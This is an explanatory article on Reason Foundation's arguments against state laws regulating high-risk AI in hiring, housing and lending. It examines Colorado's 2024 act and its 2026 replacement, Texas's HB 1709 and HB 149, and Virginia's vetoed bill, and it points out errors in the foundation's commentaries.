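# Reason Foundation's Analysis of State AI Legislation

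## Reason Foundation and the state bills on high-risk AI

Reason Foundation is an American libertarian think tank with offices in Los Angeles and Washington, D.C. It works on subjects including pensions, highways and drug policy. Since 2024 its writers have also argued against state bills on "high-risk" artificial intelligence, meaning software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. Colorado passed the first broad law of this kind, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024, then repealed and replaced it two years later, before its main requirements took effect. Legislators in Texas and Virginia took up similar bills in between.

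The foundation also publishes *Reason* magazine, and the two are easily confused. The magazine's journalists write for general readers. The foundation's policy staff write commentaries, policy briefs, longer studies and testimony, much of it about particular bills, and publish on a separate website. The magazine also ran an article on Colorado's law, "Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation," by Adam Thierer, whose Reason author page lists him as a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a different think tank.

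Max Gulker is Reason Foundation's managing director of technology policy. He previously spent five years at the American Institute for Economic Research, according to the foundation's *Max Gulker* page. The foundation's *Technology* index lists his commentary with Marc Scribner in favor of a moratorium on state AI laws and another with Gregory Ferenstein on AI and housing discrimination. Ferenstein has written several of the AI pieces, though his title on the foundation's *Gregory Ferenstein* page is senior fellow in drug policy. The foundation's *Testimonies* list names Caden Rosenbaum as Gulker's co-author on March 2026 testimony on a set of Michigan bills about children online.

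Reason Foundation makes most of its argument about high-risk AI in two commentaries. The first, *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers*, followed Governor Jared Polis's signing of SB 24-205 on May 17, 2024. Jen Sidorova wrote the second, *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas*, in early 2025, while a Texas House committee was still considering the Texas bill.

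The foundation generally argues that states should enforce their existing civil rights and consumer protection laws rather than write separate discrimination rules for AI. Sidorova urged Texas policymakers to "focus on enforcing these laws," and Ferenstein repeated the point in Reason Foundation's *Colorado can lead on AI fairness without a regulatory straitjacket*. This position does not extend to every use of AI. In a commentary listed on Reason Foundation's *Richard Sill* page, Sill, a technology policy analyst, called for clear rules and human oversight when government agencies use AI.

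### What counted as high-risk

Colorado's act best shows how these bills work, because it became law and others resemble it. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group that wrote a brief on the act, traced its framework to Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, by state senator James Maroney. Utah had also passed an AI consumer protection law two months before Colorado's, but *A Deep Dive into Colorado’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis from the National Association of Attorneys General, described Colorado's requirements as farther-reaching, particularly its new general duty of care. Sponsors introduced the bill on April 10, and both chambers had passed it by May 8, less than a month later, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary page, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

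The act classified software by its use. Under Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), an AI system was any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It became a high-risk AI system if it made a consequential decision, or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision was one with "a material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident could get any of eight things, or on the cost or terms:

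- education
- employment
- a financial or lending service
- an essential government service
- health care
- housing
- insurance
- a legal service

Much of the act's reach depended on its definition of "substantial factor." A factor was substantial if it assisted in making the decision, could alter the outcome, and came from an AI system. The term included any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a person that someone used "as a basis" for the decision. So a system could be high-risk even if a human made the final choice, and the act set no minimum weight that the human had to give to the output.

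The definition excluded systems intended for "a narrow procedural task." It also excluded systems that look for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, provided they were not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. The act then excluded 18 ordinary technologies, including calculators, databases, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, spam filters, and chatbots that answer questions under a use policy barring discriminatory or harmful content. This last exclusion did not apply if the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. For example, the act would have covered a spreadsheet with an AI feature that scored rental applicants.

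The act treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to Colorado's existing insurance rules on algorithms and predictive models. It treated banks and credit unions the same way if their regulators examined them under guidance at least as strict as the act. It also exempted systems approved by a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration.

Suppose a Denver company with 200 employees buys a résumé-screening tool that scores applicants against the job description and ranks them, and a recruiter interviews those at the top. The ranking is a recommendation about a person, the recruiter relies on it in choosing whom to interview, and a different ranking could change who gets the job. The tool is therefore a high-risk AI system, the vendor is its developer, and the Denver company is its deployer. A National Law Review article for employers likewise concluded that they would "almost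 certainly be deployers of high-risk AI systems, particularly in hiring."

The company could also have become a developer, because the term covered anyone who deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Retraining the tool on the company's own past hires might well have qualified as such a change.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

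The act's central duty was to guard against algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected trait. The traits included race, sex, age, disability, limited proficiency in English and reproductive health. The definition excluded a company's own testing for bias and the use of AI to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

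"Treatment" and "impact" correspond to two older ideas in discrimination law. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. If the Denver company preferred men and had the vendor mark down anyone who attended a women's college, that would be disparate treatment, and it would be illegal with or without software.

A hiring tool can have a disparate impact even if no one intends it to discriminate. Suppose the tool awards points for an unbroken work history, and more women than men in the applicant pool have taken time out to raise children. If 100 of the 200 men and 30 of the 100 women who apply reach the interview list, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.6.

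In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for such ratios in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this "four-fifths rule," a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The Denver company interviewed 30 women and would have needed to interview 40 to reach 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 does not decide a case, however. A gap of this size can arise by chance in a small applicant pool. An employer can also defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Here, the company would have to show that an unbroken work history has something to do with performing the job. Even then, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

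Federal law recognized disparate impact long before the AI bills. The Supreme Court accepted it in employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The Court extended it to age discrimination in employment in 2005, with an easier defense for employers, and to housing in 2015. The law on credit is less settled, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact and the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the act covers such claims.

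Colorado's act contained no numerical threshold such as the four-fifths rule, but the word "unlawful" partly limited which gaps counted as algorithmic discrimination. On an ordinary reading, a gap that other discrimination law permits because the employer can justify it would not have counted.

### What the vendor and the employer would have had to do

Both companies would have had to use "reasonable care" to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The vendor's duty covered only risks from the tool's intended and contracted uses. The act also required specific tasks, most of them starting February 1, 2026 in the version Polis signed.

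The vendor would have had to:

- give the employer a statement of the tool's foreseeable uses, and of any uses it knew to be harmful or inappropriate;
- document the tool's purpose, limitations and types of training data, how it had tested for discrimination before sale, and how a person should use and monitor the rankings;
- supply, as far as feasible, what the employer needed for its own impact assessment, for instance a model card (a short standard description of a model and its test results);
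- post a public summary of its high-risk AI systems and how it managed their risks, and update it within 90 days of a substantial modification;
- alert the attorney general and all known customers within 90 days of learning, from its own testing or a customer's credible report, that the tool had caused discrimination. A finding from its own testing that discrimination was reasonably likely also started the clock.

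The employer's tasks fell into two groups. Some concerned the tool as a whole:

- adopt a risk management program, with named processes and staff, that was reasonable in light of the company's size and a recognized standard such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
- complete an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, discrimination risks, inputs, outputs, performance measures and monitoring, then repeat it every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification;
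- check at least once a year that the tool was not causing algorithmic discrimination;
- describe on its website the high-risk systems it used, how it managed their risks, and what information it collected;
- report any algorithmic discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

The rest concerned individual applicants. Before the decision, the employer had to tell each one that it was using the tool and describe the system and its purpose in plain language. It also had to tell applicants about the right to opt out of profiling under Colorado's privacy law, where that right applied. The right would not have applied here, since the privacy law does not cover job applicants.

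The employer also had to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, including how and to what extent the tool had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. Applicants could correct wrong personal data and appeal, with review by a human "if technically feasible." In the example above, 300 people applied and 130 reached the interview list, so the company would have owed this explanation to the other 170 before it interviewed anyone.

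The attorney general could demand the vendor's documentation and the employer's assessments, which the companies had 90 days to produce. Neither company had to reveal trade secrets, but an employer that withheld information for that reason had to tell the applicant and give a basis for withholding it. A separate rule covered all AI systems intended to interact with consumers, including those that weren't high-risk. People had to be told they were dealing with AI unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person.

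### Small deployers, defenses and penalties

The act's small-deployer exemption covered only deployers with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees, so a 200-person company did not qualify. A smaller deployer also had to limit the system to the uses the developer had disclosed. It could not train the system on its own data, and any continued learning by the system had to draw on other sources. It also had to make available to consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had given it.

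A deployer that met all these conditions could skip the risk management program, the impact assessment, the annual review and the website statement. It still had to use reasonable care, send notices and explanations, correct errors in data, hear appeals and report discrimination. Small developers got no equivalent exemption, so a ten-person startup selling the résumé tool would have had the same duties as a large vendor.

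The act gave companies two kinds of protection if the attorney general took them to court. The first was a presumption that a developer or deployer had used reasonable care if it had carried out its listed duties and followed any rules the attorney general had issued. The attorney general could rebut the presumption with evidence.

The second was an affirmative defense for a company that had violated the act. The company had to prove that it had found and cured the violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), or internal review. It also had to prove that it otherwise complied with NIST's framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or with another framework that the act accepted.

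SB 24-205 made a violation a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act instead of setting its own fine. The Consumer Protection Act allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each affected consumer separately. If the Denver company had sent none of its 170 explanations, the theoretical maximum penalty would have been $3.4 million.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected job applicant could not have sued under it. The applicant could still have sued under Title VII or Colorado's employment discrimination law, because the act did not affect existing claims. The employer could not have relied on the act's presumption or affirmative defense in such a suit, because both applied only to cases the attorney general brought.

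## The foundation's case against Colorado's AI Act, and the law's repeal

In its 2024 commentary, Reason Foundation predicted that SB 24-205 would deter AI investment in Colorado, reduce AI employment and slow AI use, without solving any problem. It supported this prediction with several claims about the act's terms, but some don't match the text, and one of those mistakes weakens the foundation's own case.

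### The threshold for high-risk AI

The foundation called the definition of high-risk AI "far too vague" and wrote that the text gave no guidance on how much AI had to contribute to a decision before the act applied. It cited the phrase "material legal or similarly significant effect," but that phrase is part of the definition of a consequential decision and concerns which decisions the act covers. The term for AI's contribution to a decision is "substantial factor," which does not appear in the commentary.

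The Colorado General Assembly did set a threshold with that term, but it was very low because the AI output only had to be capable of altering the outcome. An employer that gave an AI score a little weight among many other factors would probably have been covered. The foundation would have had a stronger argument if it had called the definition too broad.

The foundation's example was software that filters out incomplete job applications. If the software only checks whether the applicant filled in every required box, it seems to perform a "narrow procedural task," which the act excluded. It may not even have counted as AI, since the act covered only systems that infer how to generate their outputs. But software that rejects applicants whose work experience seems too thinly described makes a judgment about them, which can keep someone from getting the job. The act did not define "narrow procedural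 task," so the foundation was right to see some uncertainty. An employer whose tool fell somewhere between these two would have had to guess, or hope that the attorney general's rules settled the matter.

### Discrimination without intent

The foundation also argued that the act departed substantially from existing discrimination law. It wrote that plaintiffs in most Colorado cases must prove intent, while under SB 24-205 a statistical pattern would be enough. It asked the legislature to return to a definition limited to intentional conduct.

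Governor Polis had raised the same objection when signing the bill. He wrote to lawmakers that the bill regulated the results of AI use "regardless of intent" and encouraged them to reexamine this before the law took effect, according to Kiowa County Press' *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*. He also wanted AI regulation considered at the federal level and warned of "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI."

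The governor nevertheless signed the bill "with reservations," Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* quotes Polis at greater length, including his statement that the law's guardrails, long timeline and limitations were "adequate for me to sign this legislation today." The foundation quoted his objection about intent but omitted this statement.

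Both Polis and the foundation overstated how new the idea was. Federal employment law has recognized disparate impact claims, which don't require proof of intent, since 1971. Most plaintiffs may well have to prove intent, because most allege intentional discrimination. A statistical gap alone would not have violated SB 24-205. The act covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, and its central duty was to use reasonable care, so a company that had done so would not have breached that duty even if a gap remained.

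The act departed from existing law mainly by imposing duties before anyone had been harmed. Under Title VII, an employer generally has to answer for its hiring tool only after someone complains. SB 24-205 required the employer to look for discrimination in advance, keep a record of the search and report what it found. An employer that had never discriminated against anyone could have violated the act by skipping its impact assessment.

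There is also a good argument against the intent-only rule the foundation wanted. Software has no intentions, and an employer that buys a résumé-screening tool often doesn't know why it ranks one applicant above another. If a tool penalizes gaps in work history and so screens out more women, an intent-only rule would rarely cover it, even if those gaps have nothing to do with the job. The counterargument is that employers can't easily predict which disparities a court will excuse, and some may give up a useful tool rather than take the risk.

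### Small firms, disclosure and the burden of proof

The foundation wrote that the reporting requirements exempted developers and deployers with fewer than 50 employees. The exemption actually covered only deployers, came with conditions, and left several duties in place. This mistake hurt the foundation's own argument, because the lack of any exemption for small developers is a better example of a burden on small business than any in the commentary.

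Other errors made the act seem more burdensome than it was. The foundation wrote that developers would have to give the public, as well as deployers, "all information detailing risks, impacts, data summaries, and mitigation plans." The act required developers to give the public only a summary and to give customers the detailed documentation. Deployers had to keep their impact assessments on file, and any assessment the attorney general requested was exempt from disclosure under Colorado's open records law.

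The foundation is mostly wrong about the burden of proof. It says a company facing "any enforcement action" would have had to prove that it had complied with the reporting requirements. The act put the burden of proof on the company in two situations: when it claimed an exemption, and when a violation had been admitted or proved and the company relied on the affirmative defense that it had found and cured the violation. Defendants normally have to prove affirmative defenses. Otherwise, the attorney general would have had to prove the violation, as usual. The foundation may have had in mind that a company would have needed records of its compliance to benefit from the act's presumption of reasonable care.

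### Whether there was a problem to solve

The foundation called the act "a solution looking for a problem," saying that nobody had documented a case of AI discrimination in Colorado. Even if true, this is weak evidence that the tools were fair, because a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether software ranked the applications, let alone how it treated everyone else. Lawsuits had also begun in other states, including one over SafeRent's tenant-screening scores.

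The act's notices and explanations would have given applicants some of the missing information. Legislators repeated this argument for the 2026 replacement bill. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, they argued that people who lose a job or housing because of automated technology deserve to know the criteria and have a chance to correct mistakes. Still, the foundation had a point about proportion, because without some measure of how often these tools discriminate, legislators could not say how much compliance work was worth requiring.

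Many supporters of the 2024 act, including Consumer Reports, labor unions and civil rights groups, thought it was too weak. Their complaint has some basis in the text, because rejected applicants could not sue under the act and companies could leave trade secrets out of the explanations they gave.

### What compliance would have cost

Neither of the foundation's Colorado commentaries gave a figure for compliance costs. The 2024 piece relied instead on two productivity results, without naming the studies in its text. One was that a 1% increase in AI deployment causes a 14% increase in worker productivity. At that rate, ten successive 1% increases in deployment would multiply a worker's output by 3.7, which is hard to believe without knowing what the study counted as deployment.

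The other result was that customer service workers with AI resolved 14% more customer issues than those without it. Even if accurate, this result has little to do with SB 24-205. Helping a support agent answer a customer's question does not normally involve a consequential decision, so the act's main duties would not have applied.

The foundation also argued that the right to appeal to a human would slow decisions and delay access to housing, jobs and government services. But the right applied only after an adverse decision, so it would not have delayed applicants who were approved.

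Better evidence on cost is scarce. The state's fiscal notes estimate a cost of roughly $2.5 million to $6 million a year, but that covers only government budgets, not private firms. The Colorado Sun's opinion piece *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) gives a much larger figure, a loss of $5.5 billion in state GDP, with 30,000 jobs at risk. It also cites a Colorado Chamber Foundation report that linked the law's passage to technology companies leaving the state. The law never took effect, so the GDP figure is a forecast. It depends heavily on assumptions about how companies would respond, and it doesn't estimate what a firm would spend on compliance.

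Some provisions would have kept that spending down. A company could have written one impact assessment for a group of comparable systems, hired a third party to write it, or reused one it had prepared under another law if the two were reasonably similar. These options might have made the work fairly routine for a large employer with a compliance department, but a company of 60 people without one would have found it harder.

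### Ferenstein's alternative

Gregory Ferenstein took a more conciliatory approach in August 2025, when Polis called a special session partly to revisit the law. Writing for Reason Foundation, Ferenstein noted that the foundation doubted the need for new discrimination laws, then offered a plan for legislators who intended to act anyway. It had three parts:

- A task force of companies, universities and nonprofits would study whether AI tools were producing discrimination in housing, education and employment. It would look at which applications were responsible, and whether the bias came from general-purpose models or from particular products built on them.
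- The task force would then work with developers, deployers and academics on remedies, such as new algorithms, ways of prompting a model, or guidelines for the people using it.
- Researchers would test these remedies against public benchmarks and publish the results, including the failures, to inform later legislation.

Participation would be voluntary. Ferenstein argued that public research and open-source tools would especially help small companies, which can't afford their own teams to work on bias.

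Ferenstein treated the lack of documented cases as a reason to investigate, because nobody yet knew how large the problem was, whereas the 2024 commentary had treated it as a reason not to regulate. Ferenstein also called fairness a legitimate concern and said that the law's supporters and Polis had valid worries about compliance costs. Ferenstein still objected to the law, warning of "extraordinary compliance costs" and adding a newer warning that the White House AI Action Plan might put federal funding at risk.

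The plan addresses a real need, but it would have had trouble getting the data. Employers and vendors with the worst results would have had the least reason to volunteer them, whereas SB 24-205 would have required them to report discrimination they discovered. Benchmarks also have limits. Ferenstein cited the Bias Benchmark for QA, which tests whether a language model relies on stereotypes when answering questions. A model could do well on it and still rank résumés unfairly if an employer told it to favor an unbroken work history.

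### From delay to repeal

In the special session, legislators delayed the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, without adopting Ferenstein's plan or a replacement law. Before the new date, Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the act in federal court, the Justice Department intervened, and a stay followed. *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the 2024 law that summer.

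Meanwhile, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's March 2026 proposal, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), would have replaced the text of the 2024 act with rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The Colorado General Assembly took the same approach in *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Polis signed on May 14, 2026. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

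State Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the 2024 act and its replacement, but was unhappy that the new version was less comprehensive. Westword's *“Massive Amounts of Money” Doomed Colorado’s Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* reports that he told fellow lawmakers the original could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending to influence AI policy. The governor's doubts and the lawsuit added to the pressure. The new law gave Reason Foundation some of what it wanted, but that doesn't show the foundation's commentaries influenced the law.

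| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act | Did the change meet the foundation's objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI output could alter the decision | Output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | Partly |
| Discrimination | Reasonable care against unlawful treatment or impact | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies | Partly |
| Risk program, impact assessment, annual review | Required | Dropped | Yes |
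| Public summaries and reports to the attorney general | Required | Dropped | Yes |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Included bias testing and data governance | Uses, training data categories, known limits, instructions and updates | Partly |
| Notice before a decision | Given directly to each person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough | Partly |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, AI's role, data types and sources | Decision and AI's role within 30 days; data details on request | Partly |
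| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable | Mostly not |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; presumption and affirmative defense | Attorney general only; usually 60 days to fix a violation first | Partly |

The legislature removed the term "algorithmic discrimination" rather than adopt the intent-only definition the foundation had asked for. It left the subject to existing law, including disparate impact where that law recognizes it. This is close to the foundation's general position that states should enforce the laws they have.

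The new act does, however, have a section on discrimination lawsuits that vendors may not like. Developers and deployers can both be liable under state discrimination law, each in proportion to its fault, for a decision that their tool materially influenced. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. A contract between them generally can't shift one company's liability for its own discrimination onto the other.

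The new law means much less paperwork for the 200-person Denver company with the résumé-screening tool. The company no longer needs a risk management program or a yearly assessment, and it can announce its use of the tool through a link near the job application. It must still send an explanation to each of the 170 applicants who didn't reach the interview list. They can ask for the name of the tool and the sources of their data, correct factual errors, and request review by a trained person with the authority to change the decision. If the company failed to send the explanations, the attorney general would normally have to give it 60 days to fix this before suing. That requirement doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations and expires at the start of 2030.

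The exemption for small deployers is gone, but they lose little because the legislature has dropped the duties it exempted them from for everyone. The act does not include Ferenstein's task force or benchmarks. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for the attorney general's office to carry out the act in the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time job.

### The rules for the new law

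The 2026 act required the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. The office filed a draft on August 11, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The draft covered when AI "materially influences" a decision and what counts as meaningful human review, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The office issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26.

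Much of the argument is again about how much AI must contribute to a decision. Under the October draft, the state would presume that a tool had materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision was consistent with it. A company could rebut this by showing, for instance, that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. Even a careful recruiter who reaches the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption. The foundation's earlier complaint about the burden of proof fits this presumption better than it fit the law in 2024.

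The foundation's example of incomplete applications is also still unsettled, and may be harder to settle under the new law. A tool counts as ADMT if it processes personal data and generates an output that someone uses in a decision, even if it infers nothing. The act excludes narrow procedural tasks unless they materially influence a consequential decision, which a filter that automatically rejects applications might do. The Chamber asked the attorney general to exclude tools that only apply cutoffs set by people.

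Colorado's law is broader in this respect than California's new rules on automated decisions, which take effect the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explained in *A view from DC* that California's rules apply only when a business uses a tool's output without meaningful human involvement, while Colorado's law can cover a tool that merely assists a decision.

Business groups also want more time. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months after publication of the final rules, and complained that the state had provided no quantitative analysis of their cost to businesses. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Among consumer advocates, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the proposed rules a positive step,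 but warned that companies could use some provisions to evade their responsibilities to Coloradans.

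## The Texas and Virginia bills and the claim that existing law is enough

In December 2024, seven months after Polis signed Colorado's act, Republican state representative Giovanni Capriglione filed a similar bill in Texas. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, known as TRAIGA or House Bill 1709, would have required developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to complete an impact assessment every year, tell consumers about the system and report any discrimination they discovered.

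HB 1709 was stricter than Colorado's act in some ways. A company with reason to know that its system broke the rules would have had to fix, suspend or withdraw it immediately. The bill would also have banned some uses of AI, including social scoring and subliminal manipulation. Fines could have reached $200,000 per violation, plus $40,000 a day for a company that continued to break the rules.

In commentary for the foundation in early 2025, Jen Sidorova predicted that the bill would drive AI companies and investment out of Texas. Some of her objections applied more to a draft that Capriglione circulated in late 2024 than to the bill he filed.

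### Private lawsuits and biometrics

Reason Foundation warned that HB 1709 would let private parties sue over banned uses of AI. Capriglione's earlier draft, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, did allow such suits, but HB 1709 left enforcement to the attorney general and state licensing agencies. The Texas Civil Justice League, a business group, noticed the change when the bill appeared and wrote that every business group that had commented on the draft had asked for it.

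Sidorova compared the supposed right to sue with Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which has produced many lawsuits over technical violations. That law allows damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and plaintiffs don't have to show actual injury. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan of a fingerprint could count as a separate violation. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that this could cost it $17 billion.

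Sidorova didn't mention that Illinois had amended the law in August 2024, about six months before the commentary, so that a person scanned repeatedly can generally recover damages only once. The comparison was also weak for the Texas draft, which let consumers seek a court declaration or an injunction, with attorney's fees, but no damages. That would have given lawyers much less reason to sue over minor violations.

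The objection to consent rules has a similar problem. Sidorova wrote that the bill would require explicit consent for emotion recognition, but that clause was in the draft and not in HB 1709. Since 2009, Texas has required companies to get consent before capturing fingerprints or face geometry for commercial purposes, so HB 1709 would not have introduced consent for biometric data. The bill would have relaxed the existing rule for most AI training.

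Sidorova's worry about banks that use biometrics to prevent fraud had more basis, though because of how the systems are developed rather than because of consent. HB 1709 would have banned identifying a specific person with a system developed from biometric identifiers and images gathered from the internet. If a bank's vendor had trained its face-recognition model on such images, the ban might have covered the bank's login check. The ban had no exception for customers who consented.

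### Comparisons with other bills

Sidorova suggested that Texas Democrats might support HB 1709 because it resembled California's Senate Bill 1047 and the European Union's AI Act. The European comparison is reasonable, since both measures regulate AI according to its use and ban manipulation and social scoring. SB 1047, however, concerned catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, while HB 1709 mainly concerned discrimination, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*. California's Democratic governor had also vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so it is an odd example of a bill that appeals to Democrats.

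The commentary also reported that a Future of Privacy Forum working group backed HB 1709, but it quoted no endorsement. The forum convened the group, called the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, to bring legislators from many states together to discuss AI policy. The forum could host such discussions without backing a member's bill, so the claim needs better evidence.

### Scope and the advantage to incumbents

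Sidorova objected mainly that HB 1709 could cover any AI tool used in fields such as hiring or housing, "regardless of its actual influence on decision-making." The bill's text contradicts this, because an AI output counted as a substantial factor only if it was likely to alter the outcome and weighed more heavily than any other factor. Colorado's 2024 act required only that the output be able to alter the outcome.

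Whether the bill's main duties applied to the résumé-screening tool would have depended on how the recruiter used it. If the ranking largely determined who got an interview, it was probably the heaviest factor. If the recruiter read every application and treated the score as one of several considerations, the duties wouldn't have applied. There was also some doubt about whether the bill protected job applicants, because it listed employment among the consequential decisions but excluded anyone acting in an employment context from its definition of "consumer."

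Some supporters thought the threshold was too high. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Meyer that a company could escape the law by having a human rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. A rubber-stamped recommendation is still the heaviest factor on a literal reading, but the company could say that its recruiter had exercised independent judgment, and the attorney general would have had trouble proving otherwise.

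The foundation also argued that the bill would favor large incumbents. The premise is sound, because an impact assessment costs a company with ten customers nearly as much as one with ten thousand. Sidorova supported the argument by citing Vice President J.D. Vance's remark that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents."

HB 1709, however, exempted every business that met the federal Small Business Administration's definition of small. Those limits vary by industry. A software publisher can have up to $47 million in annual receipts, and the limit for many manufacturers is 500 employees or more. Unlike Colorado's exemption, this one covered developers as well as deployers and released them from all the duties and bans. Most startups would have had less paperwork than their large competitors.

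Sidorova called the exemption insufficient for mid-sized firms and for startups that hoped to grow. That criticism is fair, since a company that outgrew the limit would have taken on every duty at once. A small vendor might also have lost customers because of its exemption. A large employer would have needed information from the vendor for its own impact assessment, and because an exempt vendor didn't have to supply that information, the employer might have bought from a bigger company instead. It is unclear how often this would have happened.

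### The law Texas enacted

Capriglione introduced a much narrower bill, HB 149, on March 14, 2025, as ACC's *Texas Two Step* (2025) reported. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22, according to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

| Subject | Draft, late 2024 | HB 1709 | HB 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role in a decision | Any contributing factor | Must outweigh every other factor | No high-risk category |
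| Discrimination | Reasonable care against unlawful treatment or impact | Reasonable care against unlawful discrimination | Ban on AI intended to discriminate unlawfully |
| Impact assessments | Twice a year | Once a year | None |
| Emotion recognition | Only with consent | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Private lawsuits | Over banned uses, without damages | None | None |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
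| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Sandbox for testing AI | Up to 36 months | Up to 36 months | Up to 36 months |

HB 149 removed most of what Sidorova had objected to. Under the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate. The act's new limits on identifying people from biometric data or online images apply only to government bodies. The state's older consent law still covers companies, with an exception for training most AI systems, according to Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025). The sandbox, which lets companies test AI systems without meeting some state rules, is still temporary, but companies now face far fewer duties when they leave it. Small businesses lost their exemption, as in Colorado, but few of the duties it would have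 covered remain.

The redundancy objection applies even more strongly to HB 149 than to HB 1709. Intentional discrimination by an employer or landlord was already illegal, with or without AI. HB 149 adds a way for the attorney general to seek penalties, including from a developer that builds a system to discriminate.

A Texas employer using the résumé tool doesn't have to tell applicants about it, because the act's disclosure rule covers only government agencies and health care providers. The attorney general can demand information about an AI system under the act after receiving a consumer complaint, but applicants who don't know about the tool are unlikely to complain.

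*Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the attorney general had sued no one and collected no penalties under HB 149, and that the sandbox had announced no participants. The office was instead using older consumer protection law, which doesn't require proof of intent. In October, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed Texans, including by encouraging suicide (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* described the suit as alleging breaches of consumer protection laws.

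These actions support the foundation's view that states can use generally applicable law against AI companies. However, they concern deception and safety, so they provide little evidence about whether the same approach works for discrimination in hiring or housing. Enforcement may also change soon, since Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that Texans have elected a new attorney general who has promised more consumer protection.

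### Virginia's veto

Virginia's legislature passed a high-risk AI bill, HB 2094, in early 2025. Like HB 1709, it set a higher threshold than Colorado did, because an AI output had to be the principal basis for a decision. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March. The foundation quotes Youngkin's objections that the bill was too rigid for a fast-moving industry and placed "an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups."

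Youngkin also argued in his veto message that laws on discrimination, privacy and data use already protected consumers. The veto shows that a governor shared the foundation's view, but it adds no evidence on what the bill would have cost or how well those laws worked.

### The SafeRent case

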